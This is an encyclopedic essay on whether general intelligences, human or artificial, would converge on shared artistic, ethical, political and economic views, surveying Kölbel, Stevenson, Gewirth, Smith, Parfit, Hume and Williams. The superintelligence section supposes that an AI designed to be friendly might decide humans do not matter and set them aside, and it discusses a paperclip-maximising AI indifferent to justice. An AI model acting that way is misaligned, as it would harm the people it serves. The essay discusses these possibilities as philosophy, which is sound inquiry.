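# Whether general intelligences would converge on common artistic, ethical, political or economic views

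## What convergence would mean

The question of convergence is whether general intelligences would come to share their views on art, ethics, politics and economics if they reasoned well and for long enough. A general intelligence is an agent, human or artificial, that can reason and learn across most subjects. Agents converge when they start with different views and move towards the same one as they learn and reason. Philosophers have long asked this question, and it now has practical importance because people may come to rely on AI advisers for judgements as well as facts. If two very able advisers disagree about a tax, a painting or a duty, people may want to know whether one of them is mistaken.

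In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, Kölbel sets out a short argument that one of the two advisers must be mistaken. One adviser believes some claim and the other believes its denial. If the claim is true, the second adviser believes something untrue, and if it is false, the first one does. Either way, one of them has an untrue belief and is therefore mistaken. The argument needs only ordinary logic, the truism that it is true that p exactly when p, and the principle that an untrue belief is a mistake. It doesn't depend on the subject, so it applies to the painting as well as the tax.

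Most people resist the idea that one side must be wrong in a disagreement about taste. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both have seen plenty of work by each artist, and it seems that neither would improve her view by switching. People who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted, and they count again, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty see no need to check. Kölbel objects that the view that one side is always wrong doesn't explain this difference.

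A more moderate reply is that one of the women is mistaken in the sense of holding a false belief, but neither is mistaken in the sense of having reasoned badly or ignored evidence. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu 2020) defends a version of this reply. Kölbel finds it puzzling because it implies that a fully informed thinker can follow a flawless method and still reach a false belief. Another reply is that the women don't disagree, because Olivia is only saying that she prefers Matisse and Felicity is only saying that she does not, so both are right. Kölbel himself favours a form of relativism that rejects one of the argument's premises.

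The distinction between the two senses of "mistake" matters for convergence whichever reply is best. More intelligence should reduce errors of reasoning and gaps in the evidence. If a disagreement involves neither, there is nothing for more intelligence to correct, even if one side's belief is false.

### Belief, motivation and truth

Two advisers can agree in what they believe, in what they are moved to do, and on the truth. One kind of agreement does not always bring the others, and talk of "shared values" tends to blur the differences.

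Even agreement in belief is easy to overstate, because parties can accept the same words and mean different things by them. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, cites the consensus document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. On the account he draws on, delegates reached consensus mainly by standardising demographic data while leaving phrases like "family planning" and "reproductive rights" vague enough for each party to interpret in its own way.

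Suppose two advisers both sincerely believe that rich people ought to give away half their income. Philosophers disagree about whether both must then feel some motivation to give. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* gives a simple version of the internalist view, which is that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists deny that this is necessary. The amoralist is a difficult case for internalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements but does not care about them at all.

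Philosophers disagree about whether belief can motivate anyone by itself. The dominant view, named after David Hume, is that motivation always requires a desire as well. One argument for this view is that if beliefs were enough, people with the same beliefs should have the same motivation, and often they do not. If Humeans are right, and if moral judgements are beliefs, two advisers could agree on every moral question and still act differently because they have different desires.

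Internalism would narrow that gap but not close it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people would aim at what is actually good, points out that people who would be moved by a moral truth may prefer not to learn it, just as people avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If externalism is right, they could also hear the lecture, agree with all of it and still not give. The essay also distinguishes two motives. Alice may want to help the poor and happen to think that doing so is best, or she may want to do whatever is best and help the poor only while she believes that is it. A good argument for another cause would change what she does only in the second case, so two people who do the same good works today may act differently after hearing it.

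General intelligences can agree on the truth about a question only if there is one. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and moral antirealism is the view that none are true in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes a weaker view common to realist accounts, that moral claims purport to report facts and at least some of them succeed, and says that only some accounts add independence from human thought. The stronger definition is the useful one for convergence, because if a claim is true only because of what one community wants, another community has no obvious reason to arrive at it.

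The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that the moral status of an act usually depends on minds in some way, for instance on what the agent intended or how much pain followed. A realist can accept this. By "independently", she means that thinking an act permissible does not make it so.

### Humans, or any mind at all

Forethought suggests that readers who find the word "realism" confusing can instead ask whether humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether only beings with similar starting points would. Evidence about human agreement bears mainly on the narrower claim, that beings with similar starting points would converge. Humans have similar bodies, long childhoods and a need for one another's company, and an AI or an alien might share none of these. If every known culture held the same norm, we would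 learn a good deal about human minds but much less about minds in general.

*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue intended goals, describes possibilities ranging from the most convergent to the least. In the most convergent case, there are facts about what preferences one should have, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them, with rare exceptions. In a weaker case, most intelligent beings can discover moral facts and be motivated by them, but only with a part of the mind that lacks full control, so they share some values and differ on others. In a less convergent case, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection still settles at a point that depends on their psychology. In a still less convergent case, reflection does not settle, and its outcome may depend on something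 as minor as whether the person had a cup of coffee first.

The same post describes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's position that there are moral facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them. Moral realism and universal convergence are therefore separate claims, because someone can believe in moral facts without expecting all minds to converge on them.

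Compromise is also different from convergence, and can succeed where convergence fails. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob starts recycling on the condition that Annie stops littering. Both think the world has improved, though neither has changed their mind about what matters.

It also matters whether the agents agree on final values, which are things they value for their own sake, or on instrumental values, which are things they value because they help to get something else. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Forethought thinks this is poor evidence that they share final values, since those goods serve almost any end. For example, one theory might say that only pleasure makes a life go well, and another that only satisfying preferences does. Both recommend good health,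 though neither treats it as good in itself. With enough technology, their recommendations differ. Following the first might lead to undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and under the second theory that could be a worse life than the one it replaced.

### What makes minds agree

If a hundred advisers endorse the same tax, the weight of their agreement depends on how they reached it. Miller discusses a test from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: a second expert's agreement adds weight only to the extent that she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, if an adviser who gets yes-or-no questions right 70% of the time says yes, a listener who began at even odds should now be 70% confident. If a second adviser of equal skill works the question out independently and also says yes, the listener's confidence should rise to about 84%. If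 she instead repeats whatever the first adviser says, it should stay at 70%, even if a thousand others do the same.

Independent advisers agree because each has her own contact with the facts. The adviser who repeats another is imitating. Miller's example of imitation is a group that blindly follows a guru, whose joint opinion is worth exactly as much as the guru's. A common cause is a shared source, such as the same training text or upbringing, that makes agents agree whether or not they are right. It is harder to detect than imitation because no agent copies another. Language models, the AI systems behind today's AI advisers, learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, so two models that have learned from much the same text may agree for that reason alone.

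Pressure can also produce agreement. Soviet biologists who declined to support Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked the Gulag. American geneticists faced no such threat in 1956, but their consensus report on atomic radiation hid major disagreements about safe doses. According to the account Miller relies on, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Views adopted under pressure can also become sincere. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but it doesn't show what started the change.

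Unlike the other routes to agreement, selection can bring a population to a single view without anyone changing their mind. Forethought observes that people who care about the distant future save more, so over time their outlook may come to control a larger share of the world's wealth. Surveys at the start and end of this process would show views coming together, but it falls outside the definition of convergence because no individual has moved towards anyone else. It also gives no evidence about whether the outlook that spread is right.

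Miller proposes treating a scientific consensus as based on knowledge when that is the best explanation of the agreement. He looks for common standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion, and social diversity among those who agree, all of which come in degrees. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science whose challenge he takes up, argues that scientists have often reached consensus through an accidental combination of factors such as ideology and pride, so even a large, varied and uncoerced group might agree on something it does not know. Miller accepts that his inference can fail. It is even harder to apply to ethics or art. Anyone can check whether a painting's admirers come from different places, but there is no settled view of what would count as separate lines of evidence for its merit.

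### The wage law

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement in belief. In his 1948 example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a union wants higher wages and a company does not, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that ethical disputes almost always involve both kinds of disagreement, and that the disagreement in attitude makes them ethical.

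An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts work. A law raises the pay of 100 workers by $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total, but some workers lose their jobs, each worth $20,000. Adviser A expects 2 lost jobs and adviser B expects 8. After pooling their evidence, both expect 4. Adviser C accepts that estimate but counts job losses double.

| Adviser | Jobs lost | Weight on job losses | Net value | Verdict |
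|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before sharing evidence | 2 | 1 | +$60,000 | For |
| B, before sharing evidence | 8 | 1 | −$60,000 | Against |
| A and B, after sharing evidence | 4 | 1 | +$20,000 | For |
| C, with the same evidence | 4 | 2 | −$60,000 | Against |

Evidence fully settled the dispute between A and B because they disagreed only about a number that evidence could help estimate. C is still opposed because she thinks a dollar lost with a job matters twice as much as a dollar added to a pay packet, not because she has misread a study.

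C's weight may still depend partly on facts. She may double the losses because she believes that unemployment does lasting damage to health, which the $20,000 leaves out. In that case her weight is partly a forecast, and evidence about health could change it. Only the disagreement that remains after she has counted every such effect is a difference in values.

Even that difference does not always lead to different verdicts. With a weight of 1 the law breaks even at 5 lost jobs, and with a weight of 2 it breaks even at 2.5. If the evidence had pointed to 2 lost jobs, C would also have backed the law, with a net benefit of $20,000. If it had pointed to 6, A would also have opposed it. The two disagree only when the estimate falls between 2.5 and 5, so advisers with different weights might agree about many laws before anyone noticed that their values differed.

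Evidence can also end an agreement. Before B saw A's evidence, B and C both opposed the law by the same margin, $60,000. The evidence led B to support the law, leaving C as the only one opposed. A count of verdicts would show a new disagreement, even though everyone's beliefs had improved.

Stevenson concluded that the growth of science might leave many disputes about values permanently unsolved. That follows if one adviser gives a lost job a weight of 1, another gives it a weight of 2, and the difference is one of attitude. A moral realist can answer that this is another difference in belief, about how much a lost job really matters, and that at least one of the advisers is wrong.

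If reason leads to shared values, A and C would settle on a single weight if they thought well enough for long enough. If intelligence leaves final values open, both could become far more able and keep their original weights. This second view rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. If shared circumstances produce shared values, living with the same needs and neighbours would bring their weights together, and living with different ones might move them apart. If several answers stay reasonable, weights of 1 and 2 could both remain defensible after all the evidence and reflection there is, even if a weight of zero could not.

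## The case that reason leads to shared values

Adviser C opposed the wage law because she gave lost jobs twice the weight that adviser A did. Anyone who thinks that reason leads to shared values must explain how further thought could bring A and C to agree once they have the same evidence. Appealing to values they already share wouldn't help much, because another adviser might not share them. The most ambitious arguments start instead from something every agent has whatever its values, such as purposes or the ability to act for reasons. Immanuel Kant made the classic attempt in the eighteenth century, and Alan Gewirth, Michael Smith and Derek Parfit have since made others. Some of these arguments would lead agents only to shared beliefs, while others would lead them to shared motives as well.

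### From purposes to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent contradicts itself unless it accepts that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* defines freedom as control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice, and well-being as the general conditions of successful action, from life, health and food up to education and self-esteem.

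The argument runs in the first person, from inside the agent's own point of view. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, restates its main part, which together with the final generalisation goes roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, and I regard that purpose as good.
2. I cannot pursue my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them.
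4. Then I also deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, because my having a right against them and their having a duty to me go together.
5. So I accept that they may interfere, and that it is permissible for me to go without freedom and well-being.
6. That contradicts my claim that I must have them, so I have to accept that I have the right.
7. My ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil. All other agents have the same ground, so I have to accept that they have the right too.

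The purpose need not be moral. A burglar thinks a burglary is worth doing, which is all that "good" means here, and he too needs to be alive and free to do it. He claims what Gewirth calls a prudential right, based only on his own needs, until the last step turns it into a moral claim.

The burglar might try to avoid that step by basing his claim on a trait that only some agents have, such as being American or male, the examples given in Pomona College's teaching handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021). Gewirth replies that the burglar would then have to say he would lack the right without that trait, whereas the earlier steps show that he must claim it simply as an agent. An abler agent cannot claim more than others either, because having purposes to fulfil does not come in degrees. But Gewirth allows that people who cannot control their behaviour by informed choice have these rights to a lesser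 extent.

Many critics reject the move from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. Suppose two people are in the sea with a plank that can hold only one. Each needs it to survive and will try to take it, but neither has to think that the other has a duty to let go. Gewirth would reply that anyone who denies the duty must accept that the other person may take the plank. The philosopher Martin Golding objected that an amoralist can reject both claims because he doesn't use words like "right" and "duty". In the same way, someone who doesn't believe in witches can deny that his neighbour is a bad witch without accepting that she is a good one.

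Gewirth had raised this objection against himself, and he agreed that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without all such concepts, but he argued that no agent can. An amoralist who can save his life only by running must accept that he ought to run, at least in the prudential sense. He cannot run if others hold him back, so he must think that he ought to be free to run. Gewirth infers that the amoralist must also think that others ought not to hold him back, which is a claim about other people's duties.

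That inference seems to face the original problem too. The amoralist's interest in staying alive gives him a reason to run, but it may give a bystander no reason to let him. Gewirth accepts that the bystander may not comply, and points out that slaves claim a right to freedom even when their masters don't recognise it. But most people think masters have a reason to free their slaves whether or not they recognise it, and the amoralist need not think the bystander has any such reason to let him run. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* defends Gewirth by arguing that prudence requires people to identify with the role of a generic agent. Someone who saw herself that way would find it harder to claim for herself what she denied to others. However, most people would call a burglar prudent if he planned carefully for his old age, even if he never thought of himself as a generic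 agent.

If Gewirth's argument works, it produces shared belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his conclusion is that all rational agents must hold that all agents have these rights, rather than that all agents do have them. Convergence requires only that agents hold this belief. The agreement would extend to politics and economics, since Gewirth thought the same principle justifies a democratic state and rights to economic democracy. Shared motivation is more doubtful. An agent cares about her own freedom from the start, and consistency may force her to believe that others have the same right to freedom, but it does not obviously make her care about their freedom. The belief would guarantee her some motivation to respect their rights only if internalism is true.

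### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises a different problem for arguments of this Kantian type. Suppose that being an agent does commit everyone to respecting others. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that commitment. If a philosopher tells her that she isn't an agent, she can ask why she should want to be one. Similarly, trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, but that gives a person a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess.

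Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, holds that people can choose not to play chess but cannot choose not to be agents. They have to choose and act, and even deciding to do nothing is a choice. David Velleman adds that anyone who asks why she should be an agent is already looking for reasons to act on, which is part of being an agent. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to try to win it.

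Korsgaard and Velleman have a good reply if agency means little more than having purposes and choosing how to pursue them, because anyone who asks Enoch's question does both. The reply is weaker if agency includes a commitment to other people's rights, because a being could ask questions, make plans and carry them out without that commitment. Calling it a shmagent would not make it any less capable. Gewirth starts with the minimal kind of agency, which is hard to escape, but he still has to derive rights from it.

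### What fully rational agents would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith asked how moral judgements can be objective and also move people to act, if motivation depends on each person's desires. Hubin explains in *Converging on values* that Smith's answer depends on distinguishing the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that justify what they do. For Smith, a person has a justifying reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it.

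Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, describes a fully rational agent as one who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and who deliberates correctly. She imagines her options properly, makes no mistakes about means and ends, isn't depressed or apathetic, and tries to make her desires coherent. None of these conditions requires her to want anything in particular, so if all fully rational agents wanted the same things, that would be a substantial result and not true by definition.

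Smith claimed that we presuppose this convergence when we talk about reasons. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to help a stranger, they assume they are discussing the same thing. If reasons depended on each speaker's own desires, each would be talking only about their own reasons. Smith also argued that a desire someone merely happens to have is arbitrary and so cannot justify anything. Bernard Williams, whose account of rational deliberation Smith largely adopted, did not require different people to end up with the same reasons.

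The convergence has to include every possible rational agent, not just the actual ones. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines a world where everyone happens to want only that there be as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only by coincidence, and in another possible world everyone might agree on something else.

Rational agents with different tastes could still agree about what to do given each set of tastes. Smith preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that if he had preferred wine, he would have had a reason to go to the local wine bar. Sobel replies that not every preference works like this, using a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He opposed cruelty, however, even in the hypothetical case where he wanted to be cruel, which makes his opposition an ideal rather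 than a taste. Smith's convergence would require rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals.

This would affect judgements about art as well as ethics. If Olivia would happily give up Matisse if she stopped enjoying him, her preference is a taste, and she and Felicity can differ. If she wants to be someone who admires Matisse whatever she comes to enjoy, her preference is an ideal, and either Felicity would have to share it or Olivia would have to lose it.

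On Smith's account, if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no justifying reasons at all. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because a person's reason to avoid pain would then depend on what every other possible rational agent wanted. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that the demand for unanimity makes Smith's account vulnerable to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. If one fully rational criminal did not want to spare his victims, sparing them would not meet Smith's condition for being right.

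Sobel suggests a weaker condition, on which there is a reason to do a particular thing only if all rational agents would want it in the circumstances. He rejects that too, but it would allow some reasons to exist even if rational agents disagreed about others. He also argues that people can discuss the same thing even if rational agents' desires would not converge. Two people can argue about what Anna has reason to do even if the answer depends on her desires, just as they can argue about what red wine does to her body. This seems right, so ordinary talk of reasons does not need Smith's condition. But reasons that apply to every agent regardless of what she wants might still need it, and on many views moral reasons are of that kind.

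Smith's account would establish more than Gewirth's, because agents would share motivations as well as beliefs. Suppose someone believes that she would want to help if she were fully rational, but has no desire to help. Her desires don't fit her belief, and becoming more rational would remove the mismatch. Smith thought that fully rational agents would all have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and the same corresponding desires.

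### Smith's second attempt

Smith now says that his attempt to show this convergence would happen was a failure. He illustrates the problem with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners who consider each other's premises and make their own beliefs and desires coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who asks which principles people could justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would have to know whose premises are credible. That seems to require knowing what is desirable, which the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle. In the book he had tried to exclude bad reasoners as guilty of groupthink or arrogance, but he could not define either without presupposing the answer.

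His newer argument begins with what makes something a good example of its kind. A good parasite feeds successfully off its host, though calling it good doesn't imply moral approval. Smith thinks agents can likewise be better or worse as agents. An ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, in any circumstances. Other agents could get in its way, and so could its own later desires, as when a writer grows old and wants to burn her early books. It might have desires that happen never to clash with anyone's, or enough power to dominate everyone else, but then its success would depend on that luck or power lasting. Smith argues that success would be more secure if every ideal agent wanted all agents to have the abilities they need, and wanted not to interfere with them. On his view, these two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents share them.

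This convergence is much narrower than the one in *The Moral Problem*, since ideal agents may otherwise want different things and live very different lives. The argument also gives little guidance on how to weigh helping against not interfering. Smith expects philosophers to settle some of this by further argument and societies to settle the rest by agreeing on rules. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he again defends two principles that agents must weigh against each other, one resembling the principles of duty-based theories and the other resembling a principle about good consequences. Advisers A and C could both accept the whole argument, want every worker to have what she needs, and still weigh a lost job differently.

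Enoch's question also applies to this argument, because a parasite, Smith's own example, can fall short of the standard for parasites without having any reason to do better. Smith could reply, like Korsgaard, that nobody can stop being an agent. But a critic could still say that a good agent is just one that satisfies its own desires, whatever they are, and that a sufficiently powerful agent might do this most reliably by controlling everyone else.

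### Parfit and the three theories

Derek Parfit's Convergence Claim, in *On What Matters* (2011), is a prediction about belief. It holds that people would have similar beliefs about what matters and what they ought to do if they met four conditions:

- They knew all the relevant facts that are not themselves about what matters or what anyone ought to do.
- They used the same concepts in making their judgements.
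- They understood the relevant arguments and thought carefully about them.
- No distorting influence, such as self-interest, affected their judgement.

The last condition faces a difficulty like the one that defeated Smith. A wish to keep one's money is a clear example of a distorting influence on views about tax. But if a critic may call an influence distorting just because it leads to the wrong answer, the claim becomes true by definition.

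Parfit also didn't expect every question to have an exact answer. Parfit (2017), *Responses*, says that comparisons between very different things are often imprecise, so that neither is better, and slightly improving one need not make it better than the other. Ideal critics might therefore agree that neither Matisse nor Picasso is the better artist.

The Convergence Claim is hardest to believe about moral philosophers, who seem to come close to meeting the conditions and still disagree. Parfit responded by arguing that the best versions of their main theories give the same answers. His argument, as outlined in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018), begins with the Kantian principle that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Some principles would make things go best, from an impartial point of view, if everyone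 accepted them. Parfit thinks that everyone has strong reasons to will those principles, and that nobody has decisively stronger self-interested reasons not to. Everyone could therefore rationally will them, and he argues that no significantly different principles pass this test.

The Kantian thus arrives at the principles of rule consequentialism, the theory that people ought to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, people ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argues that Scanlon's principles are very likely to be the same as the rule consequentialist's, and he calls the combined view the Triple Theory.

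Parfit revised the theories to make them agree. He dropped Kant's test of the policy on which a person acts, because an egoist who saves a drowning child in hope of a reward acts on a bad policy but does nothing wrong. He also changed Scanlon's theory to let the number of people affected count. Suppose doctors could give one person 20 more years of life, or give 1,000 other people 5 more years each. In Parfit's view, the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one person, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

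The argument depends heavily on the claim about self-interest. Suppose the best principles would require someone to give up her life to save several strangers. Parfit only has to say that she could rationally accept this, not that it would be irrational for her to refuse. An egoist who thinks people have reasons only to benefit themselves would deny even the weaker claim. Gewirth tries to show that such a person contradicts himself, but Parfit's argument assumes a view about reasons that the egoist rejects, so it gives him no reason to change his mind.

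Baumann notes that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists have all complained that Parfit misrepresents their theory. Agreement between the revised theories leads people to agree only if they accept the revisions. Parfit claimed there are strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but allowed that people could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted with their intuitions too often.

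Parfit described the three groups as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann grants for the sake of argument that they would all agree about which acts are right or wrong, but says they would still disagree about why. All three might condemn a broken promise. A consequentialist would say it is wrong because a rule against breaking promises has the best results, while a Kantian would say it is wrong because not everyone could will a principle that permits it. Baumann compares their theories to rival scientific theories that fit the same evidence, and argues that the remaining disagreement weakens Parfit's case for moral realism.

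The Convergence Claim is only about beliefs. Parfit did not think that moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, so they could meet all four of his conditions, agree about what is right, and still not want to do it.

### Would a superintelligence be ethical?

A superintelligence is an agent far more capable than the most capable human. Oxford University Press's 2015 essay *What might superintelligences value?* presents the question of what such an agent would want as a dispute between followers of Hume and followers of Kant. Humeans think learning about the world may show an agent how to satisfy its desires but should not change them. Kantians think some things are worth wanting, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

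The essay accepts that the Humean view looks reasonable for AI, since people might build AIs to make paperclips, win at chess or comfort the lonely. It also accepts that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in the Kantian sense. But it argues that an AI could reliably look after people only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can frustrate. Such an AI would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

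According to the essay, one route to convergence begins with the desire for knowledge. Any rational agent wants to understand the world because understanding helps with almost any goal. Superintelligences might therefore study the universe until they discovered a God or a cosmic purpose, and that discovery might change what they all wanted. It is plausible that they would all seek knowledge, but that gives them only a shared instrumental value. They would come to share final values only if there were a God or cosmic purpose to find, and if learning about it would change any rational agent's desires. A Humean could accept that they would all learn the same facts and still deny that their desires would change as a result.

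The essay also warns that superintelligences might converge on values that do not favour humans. An AI designed to be friendly might conclude that humans do not matter and set them aside for a higher purpose. Gewirth's argument, if sound, would rule out that conclusion, because humans have purposes and a rational superintelligence would therefore have to accept that they have rights. Even so, it might accept that humans have rights without being motivated to respect them.

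Steve Petersen gives a more hopeful argument in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He thinks people could not write complex goals into a machine in advance, so a superintelligence with such goals would have to learn them by reasoning about what its own goals are. It would also see especially clearly that no sharp line divides one agent's goals from another's. Petersen concludes that its reasoning about its own goals might then be ethical reasoning, since it would have no good place to draw a line between its goals and those of others. His argument resembles Smith's, which extends concern for one's own future self to everyone else. However, two things can differ without a sharp line between them, so a superintelligence might accept that its later versions differ from strangers only by degree and still care much less about strangers.

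A more modest argument concerns goals that refer to something the agent has to discover. An AI that wants to treat people justly may have to find out what justice requires, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible already knows what would count as success. Suppose that people in 1800 had built two AIs, one to follow the customs of the time and one to treat people justly. The first would have gone on permitting slavery. The second might have permitted it too, but if there are facts about justice, it could have learned through inquiry that slavery was wrong. It would then have opposed slavery without any change in its final goal.

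This argument is easier to accept than the others because it doesn't claim that reason supplies the goal. Reason would lead AIs studying the same question to shared beliefs, and each would act on those beliefs because it already wanted to do what was just. An AI that wanted only paperclips could learn the same facts about justice and go on making paperclips.

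## The case that intelligence leaves final values open

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone can never move anyone to act. The AI that learns about justice and goes on making paperclips is an extreme case of this. In Hume's view, reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, or works out causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt, and the total would not move him otherwise. Knowing that one thing causes another would not move him either if he cared about neither.

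Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse can. He added that desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world, so they cannot be false. People may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if they choose means that will not satisfy it, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. Someone who makes neither mistake is not unreasonable, even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger.

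On this view, learning facts can still change much of what people want. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Hume also thought that humans share many basic feelings, such as benevolence, resentment and kindness to children, and that people easily mistake these feelings for reason when the feelings are calm. Ten thoughtful people might therefore agree that children need protection, and each might credit reasoning, when their agreement comes from a shared instinct. A mind without that instinct could understand their arguments and still not care whether children are protected.

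A Kantian will reply that Hume's list of kinds of reasoning is incomplete, because people also reason about what they ought to do, and this reasoning may motivate them to act. Hume's argument omits this possibility rather than refuting it.

### Reasons and existing motives

Hume's claim concerns what moves people, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams made a related claim about what they have reason to do. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from the motives she already has could lead her to it. He counted loyalties, emotional reactions and personal projects among those motives, and did not assume they were selfish.

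A person's existing desires do not by themselves settle what they have reason to do. In one of his examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, so he wrongly thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic. Deliberation can correct his belief. By deliberating, someone can also work out how to satisfy several desires together, or which of two conflicting desires matters more to her. She may also imagine an outcome so vividly that she loses her desire for it or gains a new desire.

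Williams's main example comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The family thinks the reason exists anyway. Williams argued against them roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for acting, it must be possible for someone to act on it, and it would then help to explain the action.
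2. A reason that holds whatever Owen's motives are cannot by itself explain anything he does. He would first have to believe in it and so acquire a new motive.
3. A stirring speech might give him that belief, but this isn't enough for the family. They need him to reach it by deliberating correctly.
4. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If one of Owen's present motives leads to the army, he had a reason of the ordinary kind all along.
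5. If none does, it is hard to see how correct deliberation could get him there.

If Williams is right, two agents with different motives can deliberate perfectly and end up with different reasons for acting. He thought the trouble with a thoroughly selfish person is not usually irrationality. Smith, by contrast, expected fully rational agents to end up with the same reasons.

But his argument doesn't rule out convergence. He allowed that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. If something close to conversion can count as deliberation, agents who start with very different motives might still converge.

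### A test for any agreement

Even if general intelligences did converge on common views, it would be worth knowing why. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams argued that when scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. He thought there was no coherent hope of explaining ethical convergence in that way, at least for very general ethical claims. His contrast is about what would explain agreement, not about where agreement will occur, so he could be right even if everyone on Earth adopted one morality while physicists kept disagreeing.

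His contrast provides a way to test any agreement, by asking whether the best explanation of it depends on the agreed view being true. Astronomers get the same distance to the Moon from lasers and from parallax, which would be hard to explain if the Moon were not that far away. If every society came to condemn theft, a historian might explain this by the collapse of societies that tolerated it, or by the spread of one religion. If that explanation is complete, the wrongness of theft plays no part in it. This test is stricter than checking that people reached their views independently, because people who have never met may still agree for a shared reason, such as the same inherited instincts.

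In the wage-law example, the estimate of job losses that A and B came to share could pass the test, because the law's real effect on jobs would help explain their evidence. If C later stopped giving job losses double weight, a critic would ask whether something about the importance of work had changed her mind, or only being around A and B.

Williams considered the objection that people do converge on how things are when they use words like "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude". These words describe and evaluate at once, and people who understand them often agree immediately about a new case. Williams accepted that such judgements can be true. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use concepts of this kind and never question them. They might know that a boy has the quality one of their words describes. A visitor could understand the word and even accept that what they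 say is true, but be unwilling to use it himself, as many people today are with "chaste".

Members of such a society may start to ask whether these concepts are a good way to judge people. They may then stop using them, and lose the knowledge that depended on them. Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". If so, further thought could break up a local agreement without replacing it with a wider one. Learning about optics does not make people give up colour words, because human eyes are much alike, whereas words like "chaste" serve the interests of particular communities.

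Williams tied his test to the idea of an "absolute conception" of the world, a description that any competent investigators could reach, however different from humans. Hilary Putnam criticises this idea in his lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. He points out that economics has laws about supply and demand, though nobody can define those terms in the language of physics. This is a good reason not to require that every investigator share the concepts that explain an agreement. The price of wheat can help to explain why traders agree about it even if a Martian has no concept of price.

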